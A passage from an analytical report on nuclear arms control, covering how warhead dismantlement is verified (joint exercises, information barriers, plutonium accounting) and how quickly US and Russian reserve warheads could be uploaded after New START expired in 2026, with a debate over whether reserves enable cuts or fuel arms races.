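4. Torland's staff took the bomb apart over several days. After each stage they presented its core in a new container, which the inspectors measured and sealed. The inspectors also checked that the other containers held nothing radioactive before letting them leave.
5. The core went to a monitored store, and the inspectors swept the building again.

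The detector used on the core needs an "information barrier" because its detailed readings could reveal secrets about the plutonium in a real warhead. In the British-Norwegian device, an electronic unit compared the gamma rays from the container with those expected from the declared material. It showed a green light if they matched and a red light if they did not, then deleted the readings. Inspectors who see only a coloured light need a good reason to trust the device, so the two countries designed it together from ordinary commercial parts, and the inspectors could ask to take most of those parts away and examine them.

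The light was green all four times, and Luvania's inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process. But the exercise also exposed practical weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. Torland covered its tools with shrouds, which could have concealed a container for smuggling material out. At times there were more inspectors than escorts, so some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised.

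A more basic difficulty was that nothing proved the object was an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". Torland could have put another piece of the right material in the first container, and the inspectors would have followed it to the store. The serial numbers and service records offered some reassurance, but Torland had supplied them.

Confirming that a warhead is real is probably harder for reserve warheads than for deployed ones. A country has little reason to put fakes on the missiles it relies on, so a warhead that inspectors pick from a deployed missile is likely to be real. Inspectors can't assume the same about a warhead from a bunker. If a treaty required each side to destroy part of its reserve, a cheater could hand over dummies containing some plutonium and keep the real warheads.

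### More realistic exercises

In December 2010 the two countries held another exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to wait for the inspectors to ask for things. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the building and its work. The hosts would not show them building plans or explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and detector would work on it. Fire and explosives rules also cut into their time. This suggests that the hosts' openness in 2009 had made inspection look easier than it is, although the 2010 visit was only meant to familiarise the inspectors with the site and so can't be counted as a failed inspection.

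Work on the information barrier has progressed further. Its developers tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved it, and tried it on reference samples in 2014. It can now check whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is high enough for the material to count as weapons-grade. In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

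A 1958 agreement lets the United States and Britain exchange classified weapons information, which has allowed them to study warhead monitoring in depth, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017). In an exercise in 2010 and 2011, they played two fictional countries, Tachonia and Avalonia, that had to verify each other's compliance with an arms reduction treaty. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the players negotiated which equipment to use and how to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted", even between such close allies.

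Later exercises brought in more countries. In 2017 the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden ran one called LETTERPRESS at a former British weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). France and Germany organised another, NuDiVe, at a German research centre in Jülich in 2019. Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues report that it included participants from 11 countries. The French organisers told the Nuclear Threat Initiative that they chose the dismantlement stage because the chain of custody must be broken temporarily there. Inspectors cannot watch the host's work, so they took measurements just before and after it to check that no nuclear material had gone missing. France and Germany repeated the exercise in 2022 with more advanced equipment, according to the University of Hamburg.

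IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that existing ideas "should make possible multilaterally monitored nuclear warhead dismantlement", although tough challenges remain. That seems a fair judgement of the procedures, but the 2009 and Jülich exercises used substitutes for the plutonium, and each centred on dismantling one weapon. If the United States had to dismantle 630 warheads a year, as it might under the TPNW, inspectors would have to follow two or three every working day.

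Cost is a smaller obstacle. Mayhew and colleagues cite a 1997 Department of Energy estimate that a first inspection at Pantex would cost between $2.5 million and $12 million. The higher figure included permanent inspectors, at $5.5 million a year. Even after inflation, these sums are very small compared with the cost of the new pit plant at Savannah River.

### Keeping the material out of weapons

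The United States and Russia once hoped to verify warheads and their materials together. The joint working group they set up in 1994 was supposed to arrange data exchanges on both, find ways to verify dismantlement, and control the material removed from the warheads. In May 1995 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin told their governments to negotiate an agreement that would also let each side monitor the other's stores of surplus weapons material.

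Russia ended the group's work that autumn. Mayhew and colleagues, one of whom negotiated arms treaties for Moscow, say the work effectively collapsed over the accounting of warhead stockpiles. Russia regarded its warhead stores as more sensitive than its plutonium stores, and resisted any monitoring of them except between 1991 and 1994. In 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to negotiate a binding treaty on shorter-range nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would have had to deal with warheads in storage. The United States missed this chance by declining, and by 1994 Russia had withdrawn the offer.

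Verifying materials proved easier. When Russia diluted its weapons uranium for American power stations, it didn't let American monitors watch it dismantle warheads or shred their uranium parts. The monitors could take gamma measurements between the stages and watch the later processing, including the dilution. Russian monitors watched American plants make the fuel. These arrangements gave both sides enough confidence that the uranium wasn't going back into weapons, but the United States couldn't use them to determine how many warheads Russia had dismantled or how many remained.

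Plutonium pits are harder to verify because their shape and composition are secret. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative and designed a detector with an information barrier. It gave a yes-or-no result for whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The American and Russian defence establishments both accepted the technical approach.

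They found it harder to agree on how to trust the equipment. If the IAEA supplied the detector, the host would take it apart, using methods it would not disclose, to make sure that it couldn't record secrets. These tests could take months, and afterwards the IAEA could no longer be sure that the host had not altered the detector. If the host rejected the detector, it would not say why and might never return it. Britain and Norway later tried designing the equipment jointly, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. After an inspection, their inspectors could examine every part of the equipment except the one that had processed the secret data.

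The Trilateral Initiative ended when new American and Russian administrations lost interest, according to Mayhew and Sokov, and it never settled how to make the removal of plutonium from weapons irreversible. Its detector could confirm that plutonium was still in a container, but the owner could later expel the inspectors and keep the plutonium.

### What South Africa could prove

South Africa had dismantled its six nuclear weapons in secret before inspectors arrived, so no outside observer could track them from bunker to store, and the IAEA had to check the result afterwards.

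South Africa gave the inspectors unprecedented access. Mayhew and colleagues report that they verified several things:

- All of the country's fissile material was under safeguards.
- The non-nuclear parts of the weapons no longer existed.
- South Africa had fully decommissioned the programme's facilities.
- It had destroyed the specialised equipment or converted it to peaceful use.

An IAEA report noted the destruction of software from South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors also had to reconstruct the programme's history and judge whether South Africa had declared all the material it had made. In 1995, four years after the country's safeguards agreement came into force, IAEA officials reported "no indications to suggest that the initial inventory is incomplete".

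The inspectors did not claim to have proved that South Africa had hidden nothing. Getting that far had taken four years, even though there were only six weapons and the government wanted them to succeed. They also could not verify what former staff would do with their knowledge. Sixteen former weapons experts later threatened to sell secret information, although they admitted they were bluffing to get better retirement terms.

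Much of the confidence in South Africa's disarmament comes from the access it gave inspectors. North Korea gave less access. It reported in 2018 that it had destroyed its nuclear test site at Punggye-ri, but it invited only foreign journalists, not technical observers. Outsiders now suspect it of rebuilding the site.

### How much plutonium could be missing

A large nuclear power would be much harder to check, because small errors in its accounts could hide many warheads. Inspectors check a country's plutonium by starting with the amount it produced and subtracting what it used in nuclear tests, threw away as waste or sent abroad. They then compare the result with the stock they can measure.

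If American records showed 2.4 tonnes more plutonium than inspectors could find, the difference would be enough for 600 warheads at 4 kilograms each. It would be just over 2 percent of American production during the Cold War, less than half the 5 percent margin that Glaser cited.

A gap of that size would not be evidence that the United States had hidden 600 warheads, or even one. Production figures for old reactors are partly estimates, some plutonium sticks to pipes and equipment, and the amount in waste is hard to measure. There would therefore be a gap even if the United States had hidden nothing, and it could go the other way, with more plutonium in storage than expected from the records.

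But inspectors couldn't rule out hidden warheads either. If someone had diverted 100 kilograms, enough for 25 warheads, the gap might be 2.5 tonnes instead of 2.4, and the inspectors would have no way of knowing which gap to expect if nothing had been diverted. Ten warheads would need only 40 kilograms, about 0.04 percent of American production, and no country's accounts are likely to be that accurate.

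### A ladder of nine steps

Mayhew and colleagues also rate how much each of their nine steps towards disarmament would contribute to irreversibility. Adam Bernstein, who spent his career at American weapons laboratories, carried out the technical analysis. The team counts a country as rearmed once it has produced ten or more weapons. The table gives their rating of each step and their estimate of how long the step would take to reverse or how much time it would add to rearmament. They discuss feasibility without scoring it, so the last column summarises the main obstacle they describe.

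| Step | Contribution to irreversibility | Time to reverse, or delay added | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads and disable delivery systems | Limited | No figure; fairly easy to reverse | Most delivery systems also carry conventional weapons |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | No figure; easy to reverse but detectable | Secrecy of storage sites |
| Destroy pits | Moderate | Months to a year with a working factory, otherwise years | Inspectors can't see the design |
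| Stop making pits | Moderate | Months or years | Secret production |
| Destroy or disable pit factories | Significant | Several years | Small hidden workshops |
| Dispose of weapons plutonium and uranium | Significant | At least two to five years | Cost of plutonium disposal and disputes over method |
| Close military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Significant | About five years | Civil plants could replace them |
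| Stop funding weapons laboratories | Significant | No figure | Research and budgets are hard to monitor |
| Close all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civil ones | Significant | Five to ten years or more | States that rely on nuclear power would refuse |

The times are expert judgements and they overlap, so they should not be added together. The order of the ratings is more useful. The first two steps are closest to what the United States and Russia have already done, and they do the least to prevent rearmament. The last step does a great deal to prevent it and would be easy to verify at known sites, because inspectors can confirm that a plant is closed more easily than they can check what a working plant makes. It is also the step governments are least likely to accept.

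The second step is the most relevant to reserve warheads. Mayhew and colleagues note that no nuclear treaty has included a system for monitoring stored warheads or pits. Such a system would reveal the removal of a warhead but not prevent it. Seals would be easier to keep on inactive warheads than on fully serviced ones, which technicians have to open repeatedly. Inspectors would still see only the bunkers the owner had declared.

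### What NPT members said they would accept

For the same study, Mayhew and colleagues interviewed officials from NPT members and sent out an anonymous survey. Three of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states took part, along with 14 states without nuclear weapons. That is a small sample of the NPT's membership, but governments rarely publish their views on these details.

Both the nuclear-weapon states and the states without nuclear weapons mostly wanted a legally binding treaty with verification to give them confidence in each step. The states without nuclear weapons were firmest about plants that make weapons material, for which none would accept anything less. One official described political declarations as "instantaneously reversible". All three nuclear-weapon states agreed that disarmament should be adequately verifiable even if that made it harder to achieve, but a third of the states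 without nuclear weapons did not. Some of them warned against using verification as "an excuse not to disarm".

Respondents differed more over who should verify disarmament. States without nuclear weapons generally preferred the IAEA or a new international body, although many accepted that the disarming states could verify the early steps themselves. The nuclear-weapon states preferred to check one another, in some cases at all nine steps. But when asked about involving states without nuclear weapons, one of their officials replied, "how will they believe us?" Almost every respondent agreed that those states should have some role, provided they did not see weapon designs.

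The two groups also disagreed about who should pay for verification. Two-thirds of the states without nuclear weapons thought the disarming countries alone should pay, while all three nuclear-weapon states thought it was in the other states' interest to contribute.

### What inspectors could verify now

Inspectors already have proven ways to confirm that a country has destroyed missiles and launchers, diluted weapons uranium or closed a known plant. The IAEA could also safeguard plutonium from warheads much as it safeguards civilian plutonium, once workers had melted the pits to remove their secret shapes.

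Dismantlement is close to verifiable if inspectors can be sure they started with a real warhead. The methods have worked in exercises, but no treaty has used them, and the equipment still needs development. Nobody has yet shown how an inspector could confirm that a warhead taken from a reserve bunker is genuine without learning its design.

No available method could confirm that a large nuclear power had declared everything, or that a small group of its scientists was not secretly working on weapons. How much this matters depends on how many weapons remain. An uncertainty of 600 warheads is about 16 percent of the present American stockpile, too small to change the balance with Russia much. If both countries had cut to 300, the same uncertainty would be twice the size of either arsenal.

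## How quickly reserve warheads could return after New START

The United States and Russia kept reserve warheads throughout New START's fifteen years, and nothing replaced the treaty when it expired on 5 February 2026. When START I expired in December 2009, the Moscow Treaty still applied and the two governments were already negotiating New START. The 2026 expiry is therefore the first test of what governments do with reserve warheads once treaty limits are gone.

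How long an upload takes depends on where the warheads are going. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox 2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists report from shortly before the treaty expired, estimates the time needed for each part of the American force. Its warhead numbers come from Kristensen and colleagues' 2025 survey.

| American force | Warheads deployed | Maximum | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
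| Bombers | 300 | 780 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| Total | 1,670 | 3,500 | |

The time estimates are less reliable than the warhead numbers. Knox takes the times for submarines and land-based missiles from a single seminar talk by James Howe in May 2025.

Loading everything would also use about 1,830 of the 1,930 warheads in the American reserve, leaving almost no spares. Several hundred of the stored warheads are due to be retired by 2030, perhaps before crews finished loading the land-based missiles.

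### Bombers

American bombers have not been on alert with nuclear weapons since 1992. The Federation of American Scientists thinks crews could load the roughly 300 weapons at the bomber bases within days or weeks. About 480 more are in central storage at Kirtland. The Air Force would have to drive them to the bases in special vehicles, so Knox allows weeks for this step.

New START did not count weapons stored at the bases, so the United States could have moved all 480 there at any time without exceeding a limit. The treaty's end therefore made no legal difference to these weapons, which are the part of the hedge that could return fastest.

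The end of New START freed the Air Force to restore nuclear equipment to the 30 B-52s that can carry only conventional weapons. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted by The War Zone, crews had disabled such aircraft by taking out a switch and a connection box that nuclear weapons need, removing cable connectors and capping the loose wires. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 flyer at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, thought the original wiring was probably still in place and that restoring the rest would be fairly easy. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said restoring the bombers would be very expensive.

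Converting another 30 B-52s would not add weapons, though. B-52s now carry only one type of nuclear weapon, a cruise missile, and Knox counts about 500 of these missiles. The 42 B-52s she lists as nuclear-capable can already carry 840. Spreading the same missiles over more aircraft could help if some bombers were under repair or an attack destroyed a base.

### Submarines

Crews can add warheads to a submarine's missiles only in port. Bringing in the whole fleet at once would leave none of these missiles at sea, so the Navy would rotate the submarines through port between patrols.

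The fleet has 14 submarines with 20 open launch tubes each, so it could carry 2,240 warheads at eight per missile. Knox's lower maximum of 1,920 is the capacity of 12 submarines, which fits the assumption in the Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (2023) that a few boats are always out of service for maintenance.

The Navy probably wouldn't load every missile with eight warheads, because a submarine could then not fire just one or two warheads, and a president would have fewer options for a small strike. Mainly for this reason, the Federation of American Scientists considers an increase of 400 to 500 warheads more realistic, about half of what Knox's table allows.

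Reopening the four closed tubes on each submarine would be slower. The federation expects the work to take several months, if not years, and to meet "significant internal opposition". In 2023 the federation thought the United States was unlikely to try, because the new Columbia class will soon replace these boats. Congress nevertheless provided $62 million in July 2025 for conversion work after 1 March 2026.

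Interest in the closed tubes on the old submarines comes partly from plans for the new ones. The Navy plans at least 12 new submarines with 16 tubes each, for a total of at least 192 tubes, compared with 280 open tubes today. But work on the closed tubes would compete with keeping the old submarines in service. Wolfe (2026), testifying to Congress for the Navy office responsible for the Trident missile, said the Navy needed a robust programme to manage the old submarines' ageing until their replacements arrive.

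### Land-based missiles

The 400 Minuteman IIIs stand in separate silos across five states. To add warheads, crews must travel to each silo, open it and work on the front section of the missile, while guarded convoys bring the warheads from storage. At least some missiles also need a new "bus", the platform that carries several warheads and releases them one at a time. About half the missiles could take three warheads each, which accounts for Knox's 400 extra warheads.

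The Pentagon estimated in 2002 that uploading would take up to a year for each squadron, which gives Howe's estimate some support. A squadron has 50 missiles, so the 200 that can take three warheads might need four years if crews worked on one squadron at a time. Several teams working at once would be faster, but the federation points out that the United States is short of people, money and time for such work because its programme to replace its nuclear forces is already late. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the country still needed to look seriously at what uploading these missiles would involve.

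Knox considers adding warheads to silo-based missiles the most dangerous option as well as the slowest. Silos can't move, so an enemy that struck first could destroy three warheads by hitting one silo. That would add to the pressure on a president to launch the missiles on warning of an attack, before anyone could be sure the warning was real.

### How much each side could load

The federation's 2023 study estimated the most that each country could load, and Knox made a similar estimate three years later.

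| Maximum warheads | United States, 2023 study | United States, Knox | Russia, 2023 study | Russia, Knox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 950 | 800 | 1,197 | 1,254 |
| Submarines | 1,920 | 1,920 | 832 | 992 |
| Bombers | Nearly 700 | 780 | Nearly 600 | 586 |
| Total | About 3,570 | 3,500 | About 2,630 | 2,832 |

Knox uses warhead counts from the Federation of American Scientists' team, so the similar totals are not independent confirmation. The 2023 study assumes that crews fill every available place on the missiles, that the closed American submarine tubes stay closed, and that Russia has about 50 working bombers. The federation describes the results as projections, not predictions. Its higher figure for American land-based missiles seems to come from refilling 50 empty silos that the Air Force keeps in working order, with three warheads on each missile.

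Knox's total for Russia is the sum of all the long-range warheads the country was thought to own in 2025, 1,718 deployed and 1,114 stored. Kristensen and colleagues have since revised these estimates to 1,796 and 810, so the same method would now give about 2,600.

Estimates of how many warheads Russia could add to its missiles are even less certain. In February 2026 the federation estimated that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles, but its team's March survey implies only 200. Knox assumes that Russia, like the United States, would need weeks for its bombers, months for its submarines and years for its land-based missiles, but there is much less public information to support this for Russia.

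### From Putin's offer to the Shenzhen summit

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after it expired, provided the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the balance between them. He did not offer to resume inspections. Foreign Minister Lavrov said no negotiations were necessary and Washington only had to state that it would not exceed the limits. Knox calls this a serious departure from Moscow's position in 2023, when Putin suspended Russia's participation and said arms control could not be separated from the war in Ukraine.

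President Trump said in October that the offer sounded "like a good idea to me", but in January he told The New York Times "if it expires, it expires", according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

Two days before the deadline, Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American team that negotiated New START, urged the Senate Armed Services Committee to accept another year of limits. She argued that this would let the United States prepare for China's growing arsenal without also facing a "rapid Russian upload campaign" that drew on Russia's reserve warheads. Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Tim Morrison, an official in the first Trump administration, disagreed because the treaty left too much out.

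On 4 February the Russian Foreign Ministry said it assumed that neither country was bound any longer and both were free to choose their next steps. The Kremlin repeated Putin's call for restraint that day. On 5 February the news site Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were working on a voluntary promise to keep the limits for at least six months. Asked whether the two governments had reached such a deal, the White House press secretary replied "Not to my knowledge", according to The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Trump wrote that experts should work on a new treaty instead of extending a badly negotiated one.

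Trump apparently never answered Putin before the treaty expired. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, made the refusal explicit in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said it would be "irresponsible and short-sighted" to extend limits with Russia alone while China expanded its arsenal. He also complained that New START had covered almost all deployed American weapons but only a fraction of Russia's, because it left out shorter-range weapons.

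In his speech, DiNanno said the United States could draw on its "non-deployed nuclear capacity" if the president ordered it. The possible steps he listed included new shorter-range weapons and an expansion of current forces, but he announced no decision to take any of them.

By mid-February, Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, had said that it kept the capability and training to put several warheads on its missiles and to make every B-52 nuclear-capable. It would not comment on what its forces were doing. The command had taken almost the same position in June 2025, when its commander at the time, General Thomas Bussiere, said it was "ready and prepared to execute" an order to make those changes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*.

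The Minuteman III test of 3 March is also weak evidence of a change. Exchange Monitor, citing a press release from the command, reported that the missile carried two unarmed re-entry vehicles, but the Air Force had sometimes flown these missiles with more than one while New START was in force.

In October, Trump said in a television interview that he was talking to Russia and China about "denuclearisation", according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The three presidents met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November for their countries' first three-way summit. They repeated the long-standing declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. They also agreed to hold talks on non-proliferation and on ways to lower the risk of nuclear war. They announced no limits on deployed or stored warheads, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi,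 Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China still wanted the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepted any limits.

Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told reporters the next day that the summit could become a starting point, RIA Novosti reported. But he saw no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin, either with the United States alone or among all three countries.

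### What had happened by December 2026

Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that an American upload had already started, with the Navy putting more ICBMs onto some submarines. This is probably a mistake. Submarines don't carry ICBMs, and the item quotes no Navy statement. It draws on a New York Times article that, according to a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *NYT*, was about what the United States could now do, including loading missiles into the four closed tubes. The money for reopening those tubes was also for work after 1 March.

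Later statements from Navy officers also suggest that the number of working missile tubes has not changed. Admiral Correll of US Strategic Command described the "existing capability" in 2026 as 14 submarines with 20 tubes each, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October article for the US Naval Institute by a serving officer, also gave 20 working tubes per boat. Wolfe had given the Senate the same number while the treaty was in force. These statements don't rule out early work on one submarine, or extra warheads on missiles in the working tubes.

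| Step | Announced | Funded | Begun | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 30 more B-52s nuclear-capable | Readiness only | Congress gave authority in 2024, with no sum attached | Not confirmed | No public evidence |
| Add warheads to Minuteman IIIs | Readiness only | No known sum | Unarmed test flight only | No public evidence |
| Reopen American submarine tubes | No order announced | $62 million | Semafor's claim, unconfirmed | No public evidence |
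| Add warheads to Trident missiles | No order announced | No known sum | Not confirmed | No public evidence |
| Add warheads to Russian missiles | No order announced | Unknown | Not confirmed | No public evidence |

The empty last column is only moderate evidence that nobody has uploaded warheads. Neither country now has to tell the other how many warheads it deploys, and the United States could move bombs from Kirtland to a bomber base without announcing it. A large upload of the land-based missiles would be harder to hide because of the convoys and the work at the silos.

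There is no sign of a Russian surge either. In January 2026 the State Department estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits. Kristensen and colleagues' count of deployed Russian warheads rose by 78 between their 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the increase could reflect better information as easily as new deployments.

### Insurance, or an easier exit

Defenders of the reserve can say that it worked. By 2026 relations with Russia had collapsed, as the planners of 1994 had feared, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, had ended. Washington did not have to rush to build new warheads because it already had enough to match a Russian upload. Morrison told the Senate that treaties can be enforced only if a country can threaten a "compelling response" to cheating. Stored warheads allow the United States to make that threat without building a new factory.

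An unused reserve can't show whether it deterred Russia from uploading or Russia never meant to upload. Knox gives other reasons for Russian restraint, including the cost of the war in Ukraine and an economy under sanctions. The United States may also have needed a smaller reserve than it had. In 2012 a joint study by the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence found that even a Russian force well above New START's limits would have "little to no effect" on the American ability to retaliate, because of the American submarines at sea. The federation argued in 2023 that this was still true.

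Critics can say instead that the reserve made the limits easier to abandon. When a cap on warheads ends, a country with none in storage gains little at first, because it has to make more before it can exceed the old limit. The United States gained options immediately, and DiNanno presented them as a benefit of the treaty's expiry. In July, Gatilov went further and said the treaty ended because the United States wanted to use these options.

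DiNanno instead cited China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which would have troubled Washington even if it had no reserve warheads. The administration might well have refused an informal promise without inspections anyway.

The country with fewer long-range warheads in reserve was the one that asked to keep the limits, which suggests that a government's own reserve makes it more willing to let limits go, while its rival's reserve makes it want to keep them. Gottemoeller's testimony fits this pattern, because she wanted to keep the limits in response to what Russia had in storage. In February 2026 the administration worried less about Russia's reserve than Gottemoeller did.

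The reserve probably made it easier for Washington to reject Putin's proposal, but there is little evidence that Washington rejected it in order to deploy the reserve warheads. By Knox's estimates, the ten months to December were long enough to load both the bombers and the submarines, but nobody has shown that the United States loaded either.

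## Whether reserves make deeper cuts possible or a race more likely

Defenders of the American warhead reserve think it made New START's limits acceptable in Washington, while critics think it makes deeper cuts harder to achieve. Both positions concern countries that still have nuclear weapons, so they don't cover the separate problem of a race to rebuild after complete disarmament.

### The case for insurance

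Suppose a US president considers cutting deployed warheads from 1,550 to 1,000. If the United States dismantles the other 550 and the rival then breaks the deal, it would need years to build replacements in quantity. If it stores them instead, crews can redeploy many of them within months. Because storage makes a broken deal much less dangerous, a president who doubts the rival's intentions might still agree to the cut.

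After the Shenzhen summit, President Trump told Reuters it was very hard for anybody to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half", and called it hard "psychologically", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. Storing warheads instead of dismantling them avoids some of this difficulty because the government still has them. But 4,000 is roughly the whole American stockpile, including stored warheads, so Trump seems to regard those as something to lose as well.

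Legislatures and allies may also need persuading. A third of the US Senate can block a treaty, and the government can point to a reserve to reassure doubtful senators. Allies that rely on American nuclear weapons may worry less about a smaller deployed force if they know it can grow again. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, lists reassuring allies among the three main aims of American nuclear strategy since the 1960s. He also accepts that keeping the last limit in place would have reassured some allies, so their worries aren't always a reason to keep a large reserve.

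### The case that reserves cause races

Governments can't be sure what a rival intends, so cautious planners count every warhead it could deploy. The United States and Russia deploy almost the same number today, but Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, quotes an estimate by Pranay Vaddi, President Biden's arms control adviser, that the United States could deploy roughly 3,700 and Russia roughly 2,800. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, adds a worst case of his own, in which Russia has up to 2,000 more strategic warheads than the Federation of American Scientists estimates. In 2010, Rose Gottemoeller had warned that without New START's inspections the United States would drift towards "worst-case analysis and policymaking".

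American officials treat China's stored warheads much as Russian officials treat America's. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that China had about 620 warheads at the start of 2026, with only about 34 of them deployed. Americans who want a larger force cite the total of 620, or the Pentagon's forecast of more than 1,000 by 2030, and hardly ever the 34 deployed. This is fairly good evidence that governments plan against a rival's full potential.

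Stored warheads can also be a reason to end a limit. Schneider argues that uploading is the only way to significantly increase American nuclear strength for some years, and that an extension of New START would have prevented it. He cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that loading up to 3,500 warheads would cost $100 million. The main building of the new pit plant at Savannah River will cost about 235 times as much. Schneider also rejects the limits for other reasons, including Russian violations and China's build-up.

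### How the advantage grows as forces shrink

Suppose two states each deploy 1,500 warheads, and one can quickly add 1,000 from storage. It would then have 2,500 to its rival's 1,500, a ratio of 1.67. If both states first cut to 300 deployed warheads but the reserve stayed the same, it would have 1,300 to 300, a ratio of 4.33. In general, the ratio is 1 + *R*/*D*, where *R* is the reserve and *D* is the number each side deploys, so it rises as *D* falls unless *R* falls at least in proportion.

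| What happens | Ratio from 1,500 deployed | Ratio from 300 deployed |
|---|---|---|
| One side adds 1,000 | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| One side adds a reserve cut in proportion (1,000, then 200) | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| One side adds 50 a month, after three months | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Both add 1,000 at the same speed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both add 1,000, one at 100 a week and the other at 50, after ten weeks | 1.25 | 1.63 |

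If both sides hold equal reserves, neither can gain a lasting advantage by loading reserve warheads onto missiles and bombers, but the side that loads faster still gains a temporary one. That advantage is larger when fewer warheads are deployed. Slow loading helps mainly by giving the rival time to notice and respond.

The table assumes that the 1,200 warheads each side gave up no longer exist. If the state with the reserve stored its 1,200 while its rival destroyed its own, it could return to 2,500 warheads against its rival's 300, a ratio of 8.33. If both stored theirs, both could return to their original arsenals, restoring the ratio of 1.67. A state therefore has good reason not to destroy its warheads if its rival only stores its own, even if it would be happy for both to destroy theirs.

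The importance of a 4.33-to-1 advantage depends heavily on how many of the rival's warheads would survive an attack. Suppose the rival keeps 100 of its 300 warheads on submarines that nobody can find and 200 in silos, one to a silo, and that two attacking warheads always destroy one silo. An attacker with 300 warheads could destroy 150 silos by using all its warheads, which would leave the rival with 150. An attacker with 1,300 could destroy all 200 silos and keep 900 warheads. The extra thousand warheads would cut the rival's possible retaliation by a third, but the 100 warheads at sea could still devastate the attacker's largest cities.

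If the rival kept all 300 warheads in silos, the larger force could destroy them all. Reserves are therefore most dangerous to a country whose weapons are easy to find. Missile defence adds to the danger, because a system that could never stop 300 warheads might stop many if only 100 were left. The Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* attributes China's build-up partly to fear that American strike weapons and missile defences could together defeat its small force. The American reserve alone is about three times the size of China's arsenal.

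### New START and the 2013 offer

The Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Without the 13 Republicans who voted for it, the treaty would have fallen seven votes short. To win them over, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the warhead laboratories and factories, and committed to modernising the missiles, submarines and bombers. Jon Kyl, who had led the bargaining for the Republicans, still voted against the treaty.

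This bargain is good evidence that senators want insurance before they accept limits, but weaker evidence that stored warheads can provide it, because the money was for production. New START didn't limit the reserve, so its approval doesn't show whether the Senate would have accepted a treaty that did. Officials evidently thought the reserve would help win approval. In July 2010, while senators were considering the treaty, General Chilton gave his assurance that the warheads in storage could cover both technical failures and political change.

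In June 2013 President Obama said in Berlin that the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, which would have lowered the number from 1,550 to about 1,035. He wanted to negotiate the cut with Russia. Weaver reports that Russia rejected American proposals for further reductions after New START, including proposals on shorter-range weapons, of which he says Russia had about ten times as many as the United States.

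The 2013 offer partly supports both sides of the argument. An American president with a large reserve was willing to make deeper cuts, as defenders of reserves would expect, but not unilaterally, even after his own government had concluded that the smaller force would be enough. Podvig had thought Moscow could cite upload potential in response to such a cut, but in 2013 Russian officials mainly objected to missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and the absence of other nuclear powers from the talks. Upload potential was probably a minor reason for Russia's refusal.

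### Limits on every warhead

A limit on all warheads, stored or deployed, would answer much of the critics' case, because a state could no longer exclude a warhead from the count by taking it off a missile. Clinton and Yeltsin moved in this direction at Helsinki. In October 2020 Russia offered to freeze the total number of warheads on both sides for a year if the United States extended New START for the same period. The first Trump administration wanted to agree on what counted as a warhead and how to verify the freeze, and the two governments reached no deal before it left office. Schneider blames Putin for blocking progress. The Quincy Institute says the second Trump administration is still interested in talks on all nuclear weapons.

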